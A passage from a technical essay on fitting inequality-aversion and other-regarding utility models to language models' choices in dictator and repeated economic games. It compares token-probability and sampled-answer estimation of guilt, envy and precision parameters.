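| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 |

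Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49, and on that basis they conclude that most of the models are unusually averse to inequality. But a guilt weight above 1 is a strange result, outside the range that Fehr and Schmidt allowed.

The likely explanation is that the dictator game can't determine all three parameters. Up to an even split, utility changes by 2 × guilt − 1 for each unit of the pot that the model offers. Beyond an even split, it falls by 1 + 2 × envy. The choice probabilities depend only on these two slopes divided by λ:

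(2 × guilt − 1) / λ and (1 + 2 × envy) / λ

Two probabilities can't identify three parameters (guilt, envy and λ). For Mistral Small 3.1, guilt of 1.53, envy of 2.09 and λ = 0.29 give the same probabilities as guilt of 0.75, envy of 0.12 and λ = 0.07. This is the same problem as before, when dictator choices identified only the product κ(2w − 1), except that envy is now also unknown.

The last column of the table shows that if envy is zero, guilt is still at least 0.70 in eight of the nine models, well above the human average. The offers are therefore still evidence of strong guilt, at least for the prompts behind these estimates, but not of strong envy, because zero envy fits every model's offers equally well.

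The offers are also compatible with a wide range of values for λ, although Cook and colleagues take its small estimate as a sign that the formula explains the models' behaviour well. Their bootstrap standard errors don't reflect this range, perhaps because the fitting software stops at a similar point each time.

Token scores would not help here, because they would give the two slopes exactly, but two slopes cannot determine three unknowns. Adding menus where both parties gain from the same option would again solve the problem.

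### A model that never gives

Gemma 3 offered nothing in every dictator prompt, an extreme case of separation, so Cook and colleagues could not estimate its parameters. The zero offers don't seem to be a formatting quirk, because in a control game where the partner picks which of the two shares to take, Gemma split the pot almost evenly, as a selfish player should.

If we treat the 120 prompts as equivalent, 120 offers of zero show only that the combined probability of all other offers is below about 2.5 percent. Token probabilities would give the actual value, once the researcher adds up the probabilities of the different ways of writing each offer.

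Suppose the score for 0.0 is 6 logits higher than the score for 0.1. The slope is then −60 per unit of the pot, whereas the sampled offers gave no finite slope. But we still can't determine Gemma's guilt from it. A completely selfish chooser with κ = 60 would produce this slope, and so would a chooser with guilt of 0.4 and κ = 300. Any guilt below 0.5 fits the slope with a suitable κ.

The scores are more useful for checking the formula. Since utility is linear up to an even split, the gap in scores between offering nothing and offering half should be five times the gap between offering nothing and offering a tenth, or 30 logits. If the gap were only 8 logits, an even split would have an appeal that the formula leaves out. The 120 sampled answers could not show this because they are all zero. The scores could also show whether Gemma comes closer to giving under the first-person prompt than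 as an adviser, even though its written answer is the same.

Researchers can also obtain variation by changing the question. When Cook and colleagues recast the game as a landlord's decision about a rent reduction, Gemma's answers were no longer all zero. Assigning it a fictional persona had the same effect, and differences between personas explained about 65 percent of the variation in its offers. These answers allow an estimate of the payoff weights Gemma applies as a landlord or as a persona such as Kayla, but the weights under the original prompts remain undetermined.

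### Offers near nothing and near half

Several models' offers cluster around 0 and 0.5, with few in between. Much of this clustering comes from combining the perspectives. The estimates for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of about 43 percent, close to what it offered as Player A. They provide little information about how the same model behaves as an adviser or when it divides money with the user.

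Clusters of answers to a single prompt are a harder problem, because the fitted utility function has only one peak. Suppose a model offers nothing half of the time and an even split the other half. If offers are restricted to tenths of the pot, the best fit gives the same probability to each of the six offers from 0 to 50 percent. Its guilt weight is exactly 0.5, which makes it indifferent between all six. The fitted model would therefore offer 10 to 40 percent two thirds of the time, although the real model never does.

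Llama 4 Maverick may be a real example. Cook and colleagues say the Llama 4 models tend to alternate between offers near zero and offers near half. But the parameters they report for Maverick imply that 64 percent of its offers fall between 10 and 40 percent of the pot and only 10 percent are even splits.

A model that switches between the selfish choice and the equal one is better described by a mixture, which gives each choice its own probability. If Maverick's first-person offers were all either 0 or 50 percent, its average of about 20 percent would mean that it split evenly roughly two times in five. The mixture replaces the payoff weight with an estimate of how often the model follows each rule.

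Token probabilities are good for detecting mixtures of rules because they give the whole distribution of offers for one prompt. When sampled offers come from prompts that vary in perspective and pot size, it is hard to tell whether the model has two peaks on every prompt or a different single peak on each. However, if the model writes a rationale before its offer, the rationale may determine which rule it follows, so finding both peaks would require sampling the rationale repeatedly.

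Mixtures are natural for human data because they can represent different types of people. Manning and Horton used them this way when they gave GPT-4o a set of short instructions based on economic theory and looked for the combination whose answers best matched those of human players. They warn that a close match in one game proves little. A model told to offer a random amount between 6 and 9 dollars could reproduce human offers from a 20-dollar pot, but the instruction would make no sense for a 5-dollar pot. A mixture fitted to a single dictator game has the same weakness, so it should also be tested on how well it predicts choices on other menus.

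### Two weights from identical probabilities

In the earlier example of a wrong utility formula, the two estimators disagreed mainly about κ. If the researcher fixes κ, the estimators can disagree about the payoff weight instead, even when the choice probabilities are identical. In the simplest case, the model decides whether to give the partner 1 dollar or keep it, and separately whether to give 10 dollars or keep them. The researcher fixes κ at 1, and the model acts on w = 0.4 for the small transfer and w = 0.2 for the large one.

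The log-odds of giving are (2w − 1) times the amount, so they are −0.2 for the small transfer and −6 for the large one. A researcher who assumes a single weight then gets these results:

| | Payoff weight | Gives 1 dollar | Gives 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 0.40 and 0.20 | 45.0% | 0.25% |
| Linear regression on log-odds gaps | 0.20 | 35.5% | 0.26% |
| Maximum likelihood on choice shares | 0.27 | 38.5% | 0.90% |

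The regression again fits the large log-odds gap at the expense of the small one. Maximum likelihood fits the small transfer more closely. For the large transfer, it predicts a log-odds gap of −4.7 instead of −6, which changes the choice share by less than one percentage point.

Neither weight describes the model well. A researcher who fitted token scores by regression and sampled answers by maximum likelihood might conclude that the model is more generous when it writes its answers out, but fitting both by maximum likelihood would remove the difference.

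With only twenty answers per transfer, the difference between the two estimates would be hard to detect, because the standard error of the sampled estimate is about 0.07, as large as the difference itself. The model would also refuse the 10-dollar transfer all twenty times in 95 percent of such experiments.

Such failures are probably common when menus vary a lot in size. Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot had almost no effect on the share a model offered. If utility were linear in dollars and κ were constant, the model would choose the highest-utility option much more consistently as the pot grew. Measuring payoffs as shares of the pot avoids the problem in their game, but on menus with different totals, a researcher would have to test whether dollars or shares fit better.

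### From choice tests to games

The most elaborate model of imperfect choice so far is the Preference-Behavior Model, which Abels and colleagues fitted to sampled answers only. Writing w for the payoff weight, their utility function is

U = (1/10) × {m × [(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff] − q × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + e × environmental outcome}

The weights m, q and e describe how much the chooser cares about money, the gap between the two payoffs, and an environmental result such as the state of a shared resource. Their absolute values add up to 1, and q is negative for a chooser who likes inequality. Dividing by 10 expresses utility in units of the ten tokens that each player receives per round.

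Relative to the money term, the formula's weight on the partner's payoff is w + q/m when the chooser is ahead and w − q/m when the chooser is behind. Choices follow a softmax with a precision parameter. The quantity κ, measured in logits per token of payoff, equals precision × m / 10. A lapse rate accounts for answers that ignore the payoffs. Repeated games require three more parameters: one for discounting later rounds, one for sometimes planning only one round ahead, and one for a tendency to repeat the previous action.

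The data came from Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B at a temperature of 0.6, with ten repetitions of some scenarios.

The payoff weight was about one half in the one-shot tests and close to zero in the games, while the weight on inequality was near zero in both. So in the tests, these models valued the partner's money about equally whether they were ahead or behind, which is hard to reconcile with the strong guilt and envy that Cook and colleagues report. The two studies used different models, menus and formulas. Cook and colleagues estimated the logarithm of the envy weight, which forced the weight to be positive, so their formula can't represent a chooser who is behind and still glad to see the partner gain.

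Parameters estimated from the tests predicted play in the games poorly, even in the final round. Parameters estimated from one game predicted play in another game better. In separate runs with assigned personas, the estimated parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the persona's intended preferences.

A fall from one half to nearly zero is several times larger than the difference between 0.27 and 0.20 in the worked example, so the situation probably affects the payoff weight more than the choice between scores and samples does. Reasoning may account for part of the fall. Abels and colleagues specify low reasoning effort for the tests but don't specify the effort level for the games.

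Some of these parameters, most clearly the lapse rate, would be easier to estimate from token scores. In a lapse, the model picks one of the eleven actions with equal probability, so every action has a probability of at least the lapse rate divided by eleven. If the least likely action has a probability of 0.0001, lapses occur in at most 0.11 percent of immediate answers.

Researchers could also use token probabilities to estimate the tendency to repeat an action. They would change the previous action in the prompt, keep the incentives the same, and measure how much the log-odds change. With sampled play, the model's own choices determine which histories occur, so some comparisons may be missing.

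A model that plans may do so in its written reasoning, so token scores taken before it has written anything could make it look short-sighted when it isn't. Precision also depends on whether the model reasons first. The tests used reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, and rescaling can't convert that precision estimate into the κ of an immediate answer at temperature 1. Token scores also wouldn't fix the poor transfer from tests to games if the model weighs payoffs differently in the two settings.

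### The written reasoning as a third source

Researchers can also use the reasoning text as data. *SUVA* (state, understanding, value and action) is a probabilistic framework for auditing language models through both their final decisions and the reasoning that leads to them. In economic games, the eight models tested, some open and some proprietary, showed both prosocial and self-interested tendencies, and their behaviour changed with cues such as reciprocity and group identity. Post-training could also systematically reshape these preferences.

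The text of an answer can reveal that a choice has little to do with a payoff weight, which neither token scores nor a count of offers could show. In the game that Cook and colleagues used, a refusal can't hurt the model, yet Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a reason for generosity in the ultimatum game. If Phi 4 acted on this reason, its offer reflects a misunderstanding of the partner's power, and a guilt parameter fitted to it would be misleading.

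A stated reason may not be the cause of the choice. When Cook and colleagues gave Mistral Small 3.1 the persona of an accountant, it still favoured nearly equal division and offered 45 percent, but justified the offer in accounting terms. They found that personas generally changed the rationale more than the preference for equity. In such cases, the model seems to choose the offer first and then fit the explanation to it.

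A researcher can test the connection between a model's written reasoning and its choices by sorting the texts into categories, such as fairness, self-interest and fear of rejection, and comparing the choices that follow. With an open-weight model, the researcher can also replace one text with another and read the new token scores. If the scores hardly change, the text is a poor guide to the preference. If they change a lot, the researcher is also estimating the probability of each kind of reasoning.

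### The parameters most at risk

Token scores and one-letter answers measure a model's immediate default behaviour, which can differ greatly from its behaviour after reasoning. OLMo 2's discounts of 39 and 17 percent are an example.

The parameter κ is the most sensitive to the data source because temperature, reasoning and the choice of estimator can all change it, so estimates of κ from different sources are rarely comparable. The payoff weight is safer to compare across sources, provided that the researcher estimates κ instead of fixing it.

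Weights that depend on rarely chosen options can also be unreliable with either kind of data. Sampled answers contain almost no information about these options. Token probabilities provide a precise number for each one, but that number may reflect how common a numeral is as much as any preference.

The estimates for Mistral Small 3.1 imply that it would offer the entire pot about once in 15,000 times. Suppose the true frequency were about once in 1,500, perhaps because 1.0 is a familiar number. With λ held at its reported value, a linear regression on the log-odds of offers above one half would then lower the envy estimate by 15 percent, from 2.09 to 1.78. Maximum likelihood on the choice shares would lower it only to about 2.06.

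The envy estimate depends more on the data source than the guilt estimate does, because models seldom offer more than half, so a dictator game provides few choices in which they end up behind. Menus with more such choices would help more than a different data source. In the earlier choice between 6 dollars each and 5 for the chooser with 12 for the partner, a model with w = 0.5 and κ = 1 takes the unequal division 92 percent of the time. A model with envy of 0.5 and the same κ takes it about 1 percent of the time. Twenty sampled answers would distinguish these two models as clearly as token probabilities from a forward pass.
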